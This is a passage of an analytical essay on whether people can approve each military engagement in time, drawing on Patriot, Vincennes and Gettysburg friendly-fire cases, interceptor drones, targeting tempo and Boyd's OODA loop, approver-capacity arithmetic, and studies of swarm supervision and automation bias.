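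President Trump said Iran had warned that it would fire 14 missiles. One officer judging them in turn over the two minutes would have had less than nine seconds for each. David Shank, a retired colonel who once ran the Army's air defence school, estimated that the crews fired two to four interceptors at each missile, or 28 to 56 for 14 missiles.

It is unclear from Caine's account how much of the firing the lieutenant controlled. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot system, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. So the lieutenant may well have been supervising a machine.

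The commanders had much more time than the lieutenant. They received warning that morning, and around sunset they ordered the batteries to point north. By then they had moved most people off the base, so few remained who could be hurt by a mistake or falling debris. They could also decide in advance that a ballistic missile from the north was hostile.

### Ukraine's interceptor drones

Ukraine's Octopus drone finds and destroys Russian attack drones in flight without needing a person to approve each intercept, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. The article argues that in a saturation attack, requiring approval can lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system act on rules that people have set beforehand.

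Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, according to CSIS. That averages about 170 a day, but Russia often concentrates them in much larger raids.

A Shahed, however, flies at around 180 kilometres an hour and takes more than two hours to cover 400 kilometres, so a person has ample time to decide whether any one of them is hostile. Defenders lack people to watch the drones and fly the interceptors. Time is short only at the very end of a chase, when the interceptor must correct its course in fractions of a second. Octopus is therefore better evidence that defenders face too many targets than that they have too little time to decide on each one.

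Whether a crew approves each Octopus strike depends on how the crew uses it. If the crew launches it at a particular drone that radar is already tracking, the crew has approved that strike and the machine only carries it out. If Octopus patrols an area and attacks whatever it recognises, the crew has approved a general rule for what to attack rather than each strike.

The other reasons for delegation apply well here. A Shahed drone has no crew, and Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights since February 2022, so a mistaken intercept is very unlikely to hit an airliner. But Ukrainian pilots hunt the same drones from planes and helicopters, and a commander would have to keep those aircraft away from interceptors that choose their own targets.

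### When the machine was wrong, and when people were

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the best-documented failures of automation in air defence. Hawley writes that Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps an operator in the loop, while its automatic mode leaves the operator on the loop, able to do little to influence an engagement except stop it.

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers expected it to fight at the edge of space, in a war where a mistaken shot would hardly matter. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriots fired at Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley warned against relying on it in 1992 and, by his account, "got nowhere".

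During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing on radar, and the battery shot it down. Commanders apparently then wanted a second look before each shot. They told crews to keep the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode.

Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He had either forgotten or never known that they were in automatic mode, and a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor's seeker switched on near where the missile should have been and locked on to a US Navy F-18.

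This is strong evidence against trusting automation in crowded airspace, and also evidence against relying on a supervisor to stop the machine. An Army board later held that the officer had enough information to abort the interceptor in flight, but Hawley thinks this was hindsight and doubts that the crew knew what they had hit. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew doesn't know when to intervene.

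The Air Force responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get permission. The rule may have prevented another mistaken shootdown, but it largely took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The captain made the decision to fire himself. According to the Navy's investigation, he had less than four minutes to make it after learning of the aircraft.

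Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but sailors told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The investigators thought stress had probably led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

The Vincennes case shows that human approval can fail even with minutes available and correct data on board, but not that automatic mode would have saved the airliner. A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft within 20 kilometres would also have destroyed it, though a rule that accounted for its civilian code and climb might not have. The captain also had a choice about the situation he faced, since he had taken the ship into Iranian waters during the fight with the gunboats.

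A US crew made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman during a Houthi attack. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile hit it. The missile fired at the other jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

The Gettysburg's captain decided to shoot, believing the jets were cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was faulty and the sailors on watch did not know it. The data link that should have shown where the jets were had also been failing. U.S. Fleet Forces Command adds that the ship had trained too little with the rest of the carrier group and that its crew did not challenge the captain forcefully enough.

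According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed that a supposed cruise missile had friendly tracks at 11:25 p.m., about when the firing began. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer who could have ordered a halt, took almost five minutes to do so.

Automatic fire would probably not have helped, because the software would have had the same faulty identification data. Another minute might have helped if the lawyer's observation had reached the ship in time, but a captain facing a real cruise missile could not safely have waited that long. Repairing the identification equipment would have made the decision easier for a person or a machine, and the Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

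Some researchers think air defence is a poor model for safe delegation. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode (2021) presents her study with Watts of 28 air defence systems. They argue that decades of automation have gradually reduced human control in particular uses of force, setting a bad precedent for what counts as meaningful control. If they are right, exempting air defence could lower the standard for other weapons even if nobody formally extends the exemption. The shootdowns support their claim that a person at the console can have very little real control, but don't establish that requiring approval for each shot would have made the defences safer, since the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg did decide to fire.

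### Where defence stops

The Patriot, Vincennes and Gettysburg cases all involved crewed aircraft. A rule that allows automatic fire only at missiles and drones protects those aircraft only if the system can tell the difference. Keeping crewed aircraft out of the area would help, but defenders often need them there. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles.

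In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The War Zone, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a Kuwaiti fighter jet fired the missiles. If so, the incident shows that even a trained pilot, and not just an automatic ground battery, can mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy during such an attack.

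Many civilians may also be in the line of fire. In January 2020, hours after firing missiles at American forces in Iraq, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176 people. An Iranian general said that the operator mistook it for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. The authorities had hours to close the airport but left it open. Closing it would have protected the passengers better than either human approval or automation.

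Another weak point is that many defensive weapons can also attack. The Navy describes Aegis as a system for fighting ships and submarines as well as aircraft. The current Phalanx model can fire at small boats, which usually have people on board, and a drone built to ram a Shahed could also dive into a truck. An exemption for defensive equipment would therefore allow too much unless it restricted what the equipment may fire at automatically, and a crew or a software update could change the equipment's targeting settings.

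The boundary is least clear when a force describes an attack on a launcher as defence. Asked whether American air strikes on Houthi launch sites risked widening the war, Cooper answered, "We're targeting those platforms that are targeting us." The strikes may have been lawful self-defence, but that does not mean there was no time for a person to approve them. Rear Adm. Mark Miguez, who commanded the carrier group, said that a Houthi missile often followed five or ten minutes after a reconnaissance drone appeared. Five minutes is little time to find and strike a launcher, but it is at least 20 times as long as a destroyer captain has once the missile is in the air.

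A launcher also has a crew and may be next to a house. In its account of existing autonomous weapons, ARI groups Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot with Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone. But Phalanx shoots at a missile that is already on its way, while a Harpy flies into enemy territory to attack a radar that people may be operating. An air force can call both air defence, since destroying the radar makes its own aircraft safer.

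## The case that the tempo is chosen

Critics of the argument for machine speed point out that a headquarters attacking from its own list of targets can usually decide how long the list is and how fast to work through it. In their view, attackers have largely created the rush they complain about by looking for more targets than they can assess and counting every delay as a loss, even when the target is a building that won't move.

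### Who sets the number of nominations

Before a nomination reaches an approver, someone has decided where to send the drones and satellites, what kinds of object the software should look for, and how high its confidence score must be before it marks one.

The last of these settings can greatly change the workload. Suppose sensors photograph 100,000 vehicles in a day, of which 200 are military. With a strict threshold, the software marks 60 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 0.1 percent of the rest, leaving people about 220 vehicles to check. With a looser threshold, it marks 90 percent of the military vehicles and 1 percent of the rest, nearly 1,200 in all. At ten minutes per vehicle, the checks would occupy one or two people around the clock under the strict threshold and eight under the looser one. A commander can therefore create or end a shortage of approvers by changing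 the threshold.

The strict setting misses 60 military vehicles that the loose one finds. But only about 15 percent of the vehicles marked under the loose setting are military, compared with 55 percent under the strict one. An overworked officer who approves everything would do far more harm with the loose setting's longer list.

A force can also start from the number of targets it wants. One European general wants to identify 3,000 a day, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI. At ten minutes per target, that would take 21 people on duty at all times. The general may have good reasons for the number, such as the size of the Russian army, but it is still a goal, and a staff that has to meet it will choose its sensors and thresholds to do so.

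Hill and Gerras expect human approval to fail in fast wars, but some of what they write supports the critics. They fear that overloaded officers will secretly change settings, including the time allowed for an answer. If an officer can lengthen that time in secret, a commander can lengthen it openly before the battle and test what happens. They also quote an Israeli intelligence officer who said that "the targets never end" with Lavender, the army's own targeting software, which produced the list of targets, and that another 36,000 were waiting.

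A large enemy force limits this freedom. If thousands of armoured vehicles are crossing a border, raising the threshold only means the defender sees fewer of them. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future methods, describes a battlefield of drone swarms, missile salvos and electronic warfare where "manual, siloed processes cannot keep pace". It wants NATO to decide and act at machine speed, and is developing a project called Next Generation Targeting for this purpose. But the swarms and salvos are mostly incoming weapons, while targeting usually means choosing what to attack. The need to respond quickly to incoming weapons doesn't show that NATO must choose its own targets quickly.

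Hart, the retired air vice-marshal who expects a war against an equal to require hundreds of strikes a day, has a stronger argument about attack. Some of the targets would be forces already advancing on NATO troops, and commanders could not choose to face fewer of them. Hart also expects the enemy to destroy headquarters or cut them off from their units. That is a good reason to let a brigade make its own decisions, but the brigade's officers could still approve each strike.

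### What Boyd meant by a faster tempo

The belief that the quicker side wins is much older than military AI. Its best-known source is John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who retired from the Air Force in 1975 and then spent years developing his ideas in a briefing. He created the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which others now use to argue that human decisions slow the whole cycle.

In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd calls for speed, so it is a misreading to quote him as an opponent of it. He writes that to win, "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", and his recommendations for air combat include high-speed weapons and fire controls that shoot quickly.

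But Boyd wanted speed mainly for the confusion it causes. The idea grew out of his thinking about fighters that could both lose and gain energy faster than an opponent. A pilot in such an aircraft can slow so abruptly that the pursuer overshoots. The opponent's picture of the fight keeps falling out of date, so he reacts to the wrong thing. On this account, a force needs to change pace faster than its enemy can follow, and sometimes that means slowing down. Grant Hammond, who wrote the introduction to the published slides, includes knowing when to slow down in what Boyd meant by rapidity.

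Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop", because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. By orientation he meant the understanding people bring to a situation from their culture and earlier experience. Software that marks trucks sooner speeds up observation, but it improves orientation only if the staff also better understands what the trucks are doing there. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, likewise reads Boyd as saying the real advantage comes from disrupting an enemy's orientation, not from speed alone.

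A force that moves too fast can damage its own understanding of the situation. *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, gives the example of a unit whose first strikes succeed, after which the software identifies patterns and analysts confirm them. Because its strikes have been succeeding, the unit may miss a change in the enemy and act ever faster on an outdated picture. White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, also warns that AI is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line from prediction to action. He wants commanders to build in restraint before the fight begins.

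Boyd's remedy for slow decisions was to trust subordinates. He disliked rigid control from above, and gave the British army at the Somme in 1916 as an example of it. He thought junior leaders who shared their commander's understanding of the situation could act without waiting for detailed orders. This is a good argument for letting a captain approve a strike instead of a general, but a much weaker one for letting nobody approve it, because the arrangement depends on people understanding one another.

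Military manuals have kept only part of this. The Company Leader's *Understanding the Tempo of Reconnaissance* (2019) quotes the US Army's definition of tempo as the speed and rhythm of operations "with respect to the enemy". Army doctrine also allows reconnaissance to be "stealthy and deliberate" instead of "rapid and forceful".

The U.S. Marine Corps teaches a less patient version. According to its tactics manual, *MCDP 1-3*, good tacticians feel guilty when idle and are always telling themselves and others, "Faster! Faster!" A footnote in the Corps' main manual, *Warfighting*, attributes to Boyd the view that whoever consistently completes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows each time. The novelist Kratman quotes the footnote at length in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*. So an officer who thinks of war as a race to complete the cycle may have learned this from official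 doctrine, long before anyone tried to sell the armed forces an AI system.

Two NATO-affiliated centres are more cautious. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* says that a force can go through its loop so quickly that it loses touch with what the enemy is doing, and that it may do better to wait for the best moment. It is also unclear whether a model of two pilots in a dogfight works for a whole campaign, where thousands of people run loops at different speeds. C2COE, NATO's centre for command and control, goes further and thinks shortening the decision itself "changes nothing" at the level where commanders plan campaigns. But it assigns speed to "the sensor and the shooter", and approval of a strike comes between the two. Its advice to planners therefore leaves open how quickly someone must approve a shot at a moving launcher.

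### The enemy as a list of targets

Boyd's loop explains the wish to be faster than an enemy. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) traces the separate wish to find and strike so many targets to the 1920s, when supporters of air power hoped to defeat a country by systematically bombing its industry. They treated an enemy as a system that an attacker could take apart by hitting the right pieces.

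During the Vietnam War, American forces put sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to process the data, hoping to find and cut North Vietnamese supply lines. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde judge the project mildly successful at best, and the enemy easily fooled the sensors. NATO nevertheless spent the later Cold War building ways to watch and digitally represent the battlefield, and planned to strike Soviet forces, logistics and infrastructure far behind the front.

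The American version, AirLand Battle, became the basis for what strategists later called the Revolution in Military Affairs, the belief that sensors, computers and precise weapons had transformed war. Precision weapons made up 8 percent of the munitions American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War and 68 percent in Iraq in 2003. American forces then used the same methods against insurgents and terrorists.

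Barrett-Taylor and Wilde think that efficiency has become a goal in itself. They borrow the military historian Martin van Creveld's distinction between efficiency, which saves time and labour, and efficacy, which achieves the purpose of the war. Van Creveld noticed that the Pentagon brought in computers to handle a growing amount of information, and that the computers then greatly increased the amount. Targeting software may have the same effect. If a force uses every hour it saves to look for more targets, its approvers will stay overloaded however good the software gets.

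The United States and its allies sent Human Terrain Teams to Iraq and Afghanistan to gather knowledge about local culture. Commanders arguably set this work aside as remote surveillance and targeting took over, partly because it was hard to fit into a process built on measurable data. A force that leaves out such knowledge decides faster, but the person approving a strike has less to judge it by.

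The Cold War part of this history also supports the other side. Soviet plans relied on fresh divisions arriving behind the first wave, so NATO had a strong reason to hit those divisions before they reached the front. Western forces may have liked systematic targeting for their own reasons and still needed it. Their long-standing preference makes it more plausible that habit drives the pace, but it doesn't show how much they could slow down against a present-day enemy. Much of the essay also concerns whether precise strikes achieve victory, rather than whether people have time to approve them.

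### Rewarding the number of strikes

A commander who could slow down may have little reason to. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) blames this on institutions that reward staffs for the number of targets they get through. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command.

In the trap that Talbert's title refers to, software sorts through the possible targets and presents the one it ranks highest. It filters out the alternatives, including other explanations of the sensor data, before the commander knows they exist. The commander still has full authority, but can use it only to approve or reject a strike on one building. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people see several options and give too much weight to the one the machine recommends. Telling officers to be more sceptical may help with automation bias, but it does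 little for someone who never sees the other options.

Talbert blames institutions more than software for this, since an organisation decides what the screen must show and how to judge its staff. He considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. If questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, most people will approve it.

Talbert proposes that doctrine require software to show rival explanations and its own uncertainty, analysts to record a judgement before seeing the software's confidence score, and whoever authorises the strike to give a one-sentence reason. Where there are enough people, he would also have different people find and approve each target. Giving a reason would take little time in most attacks. If it takes 15 seconds, a thousand strikes a day would add about four hours of work across the whole force.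 A destroyer captain with 9 to 15 seconds to decide would not have time for it, and Talbert accepts that such safeguards may have to give way in missile defence and against swarms.

His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He relies on contested reports about Lavender and on the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and he concedes that the Patriot crews could see the relevant alternatives. In a training exercise he took part in, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras missed a man who left by a side door with his head lowered, and gave that camera's footage a low priority. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the man by his walk. The exercise shows how software can hide the right answer, though the analyst found it only after another sensor suggested that the man had left.

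Others have noticed the same pressure. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at RUSI, as saying during the war that the faster tempo put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly". *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) lists incentives, along with automation bias and political resistance to accountability, among the things that undermine human oversight. *Governing Acceleration*, an undergraduate essay in the Oxford Political Review, adds that a leader who hesitates can look incompetent when software presents its advice with high confidence.

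None of this measures how much the rewards change what officers do. Pressure to buy quickly is also different from pressure to strike quickly. According to War on the Rocks, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires the Pentagon to deploy new AI models within a month. That gives officials a reason to rush software into use, perhaps before anyone has tested it properly, but the memorandum sets no quota for strikes. A better study would compare similar units that commanders judge differently, for example some by the number of targets struck and others by the share that turned out to be correct.

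Commanders may also reward speed for good reasons. Talbert himself writes that "in peer conflict, slow can be dead". A headquarters that takes an hour over an enemy battery deserves a bad mark if the battery was shelling its troops during that hour. The problem arises when it gets the same mark for taking an hour over a warehouse.

### What a delay costs

For many targets, waiting minutes or even days loses very little. Industrial sites, which cannot move, made up about 1,450 of the more than 13,000 targets that the United States struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war, according to White House figures cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Critics conclude that a force that insists on hitting such targets as fast as possible prefers speed but does not need it.

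A simple model shows how much depends on the target. Suppose an object stays where it is for an average of T minutes and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it has gone after a delay of d minutes is

1 − e^(−d/T).

A launcher that stays in place for 30 minutes on average will leave during a two-minute review about 6 percent of the time, and during a ten-minute review about 28 percent of the time. A supply depot that the enemy moves every three days on average will be moved during a ten-minute review about 0.2 percent of the time.

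Suppose one nomination in 20 is wrong, the review catches every mistake, and the force never finds a lost target again. The ten-minute review of the launcher is then worthwhile if a wrong attack is at least 5.4 times as bad as a missed launcher. The same review of the depot is worthwhile even if a wrong attack is only a twentieth as bad as missing it. Real reviewers miss some errors, which raises both thresholds, but the gap between them remains.

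A staff can use this difference to decide which nominations to review first. If 50 of a day's 1,000 nominations are launchers, one arrives every 29 minutes on average. A single officer spending ten minutes on each could keep up while the depots and factories wait. But launchers may well appear together, because the enemy wants to fire them together. The staff then needs several officers ready at once, even if they have nothing to do for much of the day.

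The model also leaves out what the target does during the delay. An artillery piece that fires six shells a minute fires 60 during a ten-minute review. The force waiting for that review loses people as well as an opportunity, so it would be absurd to call its hurry a preference. In this case critics can't simply tell the commander to wait, and have to argue for a faster review or for one by someone nearer the fighting.

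Simultaneous strikes are another reason for speed. If an air force attacks a country's radars one after another over several hours, the crews of the remaining radars have time to move or to prepare for its aircraft. Hitting all of them within minutes protects the pilots. But officers can judge each target and approve the plan days in advance, because only the strikes themselves have to happen quickly. Approval has to be fast mainly when something new appears during the raid. Suppose one drone can jam a radar for three minutes while another attacks it. If approval takes four minutes, the second drone arrives unprotected. Hill and Gerras have this sort of failure in mind when they warn about late approvals.

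Fear of the enemy's speed can also leave a force with less choice than it seems to have. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which software reports signs that an enemy is preparing missiles. Leaders receive recommended responses within minutes, while the evidence is still uncertain. If each side believes it will lose its weapons by waiting, each has a reason to strike first, even if neither wanted a war. Both have helped create that tempo, but neither can safely slow down alone. Watson sees decision speed as a growing source of military advantage, but wants forces to regulate their own tempo so that they don't lose control of a crisis.

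### What would count against the critics

The critics would be wrong about attack if slower approval had often lost something that mattered. Each case would need a real target and a weapon ready and in range. The opportunity must have been lost because of the wait for a person's decision, rather than the search, the flight time or a queue that staff had filled with targets that could wait, such as warehouses. Delegating the decision to someone closer to the fighting must also have been too slow. And the loss must have had a consequence, such as a launcher that went on to hit a town or a radar that guided a missile into an aircraft.

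Hill and Gerras predict missed opportunities of this kind but don't describe an actual case. An armed force could look for them in its own records, if it logs when software nominated each target, when a person approved it, when the weapon was launched and whether the target was still there. A few escaped launchers would prove little, because some escape under any process. The records should also show which nominations reviewers rejected and how many of those were mistakes, because catching mistakes is the benefit of the delay.

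## How many engagements people can judge in the time available

Whether people can approve every engagement is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose a force has N engagements to decide on, one person needs t seconds to judge each, and all the decisions must come within T seconds. The force then needs at least

N × t ÷ T

approvers, rounded up to a whole person. If t is longer than T, no number of approvers is enough.

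The table gives three examples. The swarm example uses the hundred drones that Murray imagined and assumes ten seconds for each drone. The other two start from 20 approvers and show how long each approver can spend on a target.

| Illustration | Decisions | Time available | Approvers | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Drone swarm, close | 100 | 30 seconds | 34 | 10 seconds |
| 1b. Same swarm, detected earlier | 100 | 10 minutes | 2 | 10 seconds |
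| 2. A goal of 1,000 decisions an hour | 1,000 | 1 hour | 20 | 72 seconds |
| 3. First day of an air campaign | 1,000 | 24 hours | 20 | about 29 minutes |

A swarm three kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds if it flies at 360 kilometres an hour, which is fast for a small drone. At 180 kilometres an hour, the defenders have a minute and need 17 people to judge the engagements. If they detect the slower swarm at 30 kilometres, they have ten minutes and need two people. In practice they have somewhat less time, because their guns or interceptors also need some of it. These figures are based on a separate engagement for each drone, although a single approval could cover a tight group.

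The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour comes from US Army targeting exercises, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If the 20 people in the targeting cell that CSIS describes shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. But a cell also includes people who find and check targets, and if only two of the 20 could approve a strike, each would have about seven seconds. It is also unclear how many of the 1,000 decisions would be approvals. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the teams as probing targets, which might include many that they look at and discard.

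The first day of the Iran war averaged one target every 86 seconds. At that pace, 20 approvers working in parallel would still have about 29 minutes for each target. Keeping 20 on duty around the clock would take 60 people working eight-hour shifts.

The formula leaves open how long a judgement should take. At 20 seconds, the time one Israeli officer reportedly spent on each target in Gaza, one person can make 180 judgements an hour and six people could meet the Army's goal. A force can make almost any staffing level look adequate by assuming a small enough t, so a claim about capacity means little without a description of what the approver checks in that time.

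If each judgement takes a fixed time, the number of engagements people can judge in defence depends mainly on detection range, as in the swarm example. In a planned attack, the commander largely sets the number of targets and the deadline, so the limits are staffing and policy.

### Queues, bursts and coordination

The formula gives a minimum, because it assumes that targets arrive evenly and that approvers never need to consult each other. By the formula, seven people are just enough to judge a thousand targets a day at ten minutes each, but they would be busy 99 percent of the time and would have almost no time to clear a backlog. The standard queueing model assumes that targets arrive at random and that the time per judgement varies around its average. In this model, the average wait with seven approvers would eventually reach nearly three hours. It would be about six minutes with eight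 approvers and under a minute with ten.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a paper on drone operators by Cummings and Mitchell (2008), cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. Keeping the approvers below that level would also take ten people instead of seven.

The force would need even more approvers if targets arrived in bursts. If half of the day's thousand targets turned up within two hours and could not wait, it would need 42 approvers during those two hours.

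People may also judge less well when their workload suddenly increases. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participants had to report its colour. When the swarm grew or shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, their accuracy hardly changed. When it grew by eight or more, they were less accurate than when it stayed the same size. Some participants said the increases made them feel panicked.

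The study is small, and noticing a missing drone is very different from judging a target, but the results suggest that a burst can make each judgement worse as well as lengthen the queue. The formula does not include this effect because it counts every ten-second judgement as equally good.

Approvers also have to share information, because two of them may be looking at the same drone, or a friendly aircraft may be crossing from one officer's part of the sky into another's. Suppose that in the 30-second swarm, each approver loses a tenth of a second per drone for every colleague whose decisions they have to follow. With 50 approvers, each judgement then takes about 15 seconds instead of ten, so the force needs all 50 instead of 34. If the loss is three tenths of a second, no number of approvers can judge all hundred drones in time. Giving each officer a separate sector avoids most of this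 delay, although drones can cross between sectors.

### Early experiments on supervising many vehicles

In the 2000s, researchers tried to work out how many uncrewed vehicles one person could supervise. One measure, called fan-out, compares how long a vehicle can manage without attention (its neglect time, NT) with how long a person needs to deal with it (the interaction time, IT):

fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1.

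A drone that can manage alone for nine minutes and then needs a minute of attention gives a fan-out of ten.

Cummings and Mitchell thought this was too optimistic, because it leaves out the time that drones spend waiting for their operator. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a second drone that needs help has to queue. An operator may also fail to notice that a drone needs help, and that can cost anything from seconds to minutes. They therefore added a waiting time, WT:

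fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

With one minute of waiting, the ten drones in the example drop to between five and six.

A simulation of these delays had one operator supervise four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, while the operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened and gave the commands to arm and fire. Including the waiting time reduced the operator's predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mostly because of the time operators took to notice a problem. Capacity still fell by 36 percent in a highly automated version in which software acted unless the operator vetoed it. So moving a person from in the loop to on the loop can shorten the queue, but the person still has to notice when something is wrong.

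*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine experiments, one of them on air traffic control. The review found that one person could handle between one and 12 vehicles, depending largely on how much of the work the software did. None of the operators had to keep a vehicle stable by hand. Those who had some help with navigation and approved the software's proposals for the mission typically managed four or five.

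The highest number, 12, came from an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight towards urgent targets while doing other tasks. Their performance fell significantly at 16. They could manage more missiles than other operators could manage drones, largely because the missiles navigated by themselves. They still approved the software's proposals about the mission, which counts against the idea that a force has to give up approval to increase capacity.

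The comparison is rough, though, because the reviewers assigned each study a level of automation afterwards, and most of the studies relied on expert observers to decide whether an operator had done well enough. The review also describes conflicting results on whether approval or a veto works better. In experiments with up to four drones, operators performed best and understood the situation best when the software had to wait for their approval, but in a scheduling experiment, a veto improved performance. These numbers all come from simulations nearly 20 years old, so they are a poor guide to what someone with current software could manage.

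### Steering a swarm and judging its targets

A much larger test came in 2021, at the end of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their team sent ground robots and small drones through a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base, and added simulated vehicles to the real ones.

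One commander at a time directed the swarm through a virtual-reality headset. The commander loaded a plan the team had made beforehand, then gave further orders, such as to survey a particular building. Software could choose suitable vehicles, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Oregon State University, where Adams works, quotes her comparing this to a quarterback choosing a play.

The researchers estimated each commander's workload every five seconds, using wearable sensors and a model of how much the commander had to look at. They classed 3.2 percent of the 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The commanders still completed their missions.

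Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped develop the system. Other people prepared the vehicles and changed the batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work among five roles. Its commander set the objectives and adjusted the plan, while someone else operated the swarm. The claim that one person controls a hundred robots can therefore leave out many of the people involved.

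The trial is good evidence that one person can steer a hundred robots, but very weak evidence that one person can judge that many targets. The main limitation is that the targets were labelled. DARPA had put up coded tags, similar to QR codes, to stand for hostile fighters, civilians, explosives and so on. A robot read the tag and looked up its meaning in a table, so nobody had to work out whether a man with a shovel was burying a mine or digging a ditch.

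In January 2026 a broadcast from China's National University of Defence Technology showed one soldier operating 200 autonomous drones, according to Vision of Humanity. Better software may well let one soldier operate 2,000 without helping that soldier tell a barracks from a school any faster. Hunt and colleagues note that software can already do most of the monitoring they tested, so operators would spend more time giving the swarm tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems.

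The number of vehicles is therefore a poor substitute for N in the formula. A hundred drones searching a desert may find two possible targets in an hour, while a single drone over a town may find fifty. Someone who can comfortably steer a hundred drones could still be overwhelmed by the number of possible targets that one drone finds.

### What a hurried approval is worth

Having enough approvers to meet the deadline helps little if automation bias leads them to accept whatever the software proposes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this bias from a military group.

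In May 2025, researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) had used the same test on 9,000 adults in nine countries. The new study compares the cadets with 702 of those adults who were of similar age and had also attended university.

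In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those rounds include ones in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public, according to the study's statistical model. The cadets had also done better in untimed practice, with 77 percent correct against the public's 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing. But the gap in switching remains after the model adjusts for this. The cadets weren't simply ignoring advice, since they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested.

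According to the study, both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of rounds. This would be a serious problem, since a reviewer who turns down good targets also harms the force. But the figure is hard to interpret because it may include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The comparison covers 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice of any kind.

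The study's results are encouraging for trained people doing a simple task, but they don't show how much time pressure affected performance, because everyone was under it. Ten seconds may be enough to compare a tail with a picture, but it isn't enough to work out who lives in a building.

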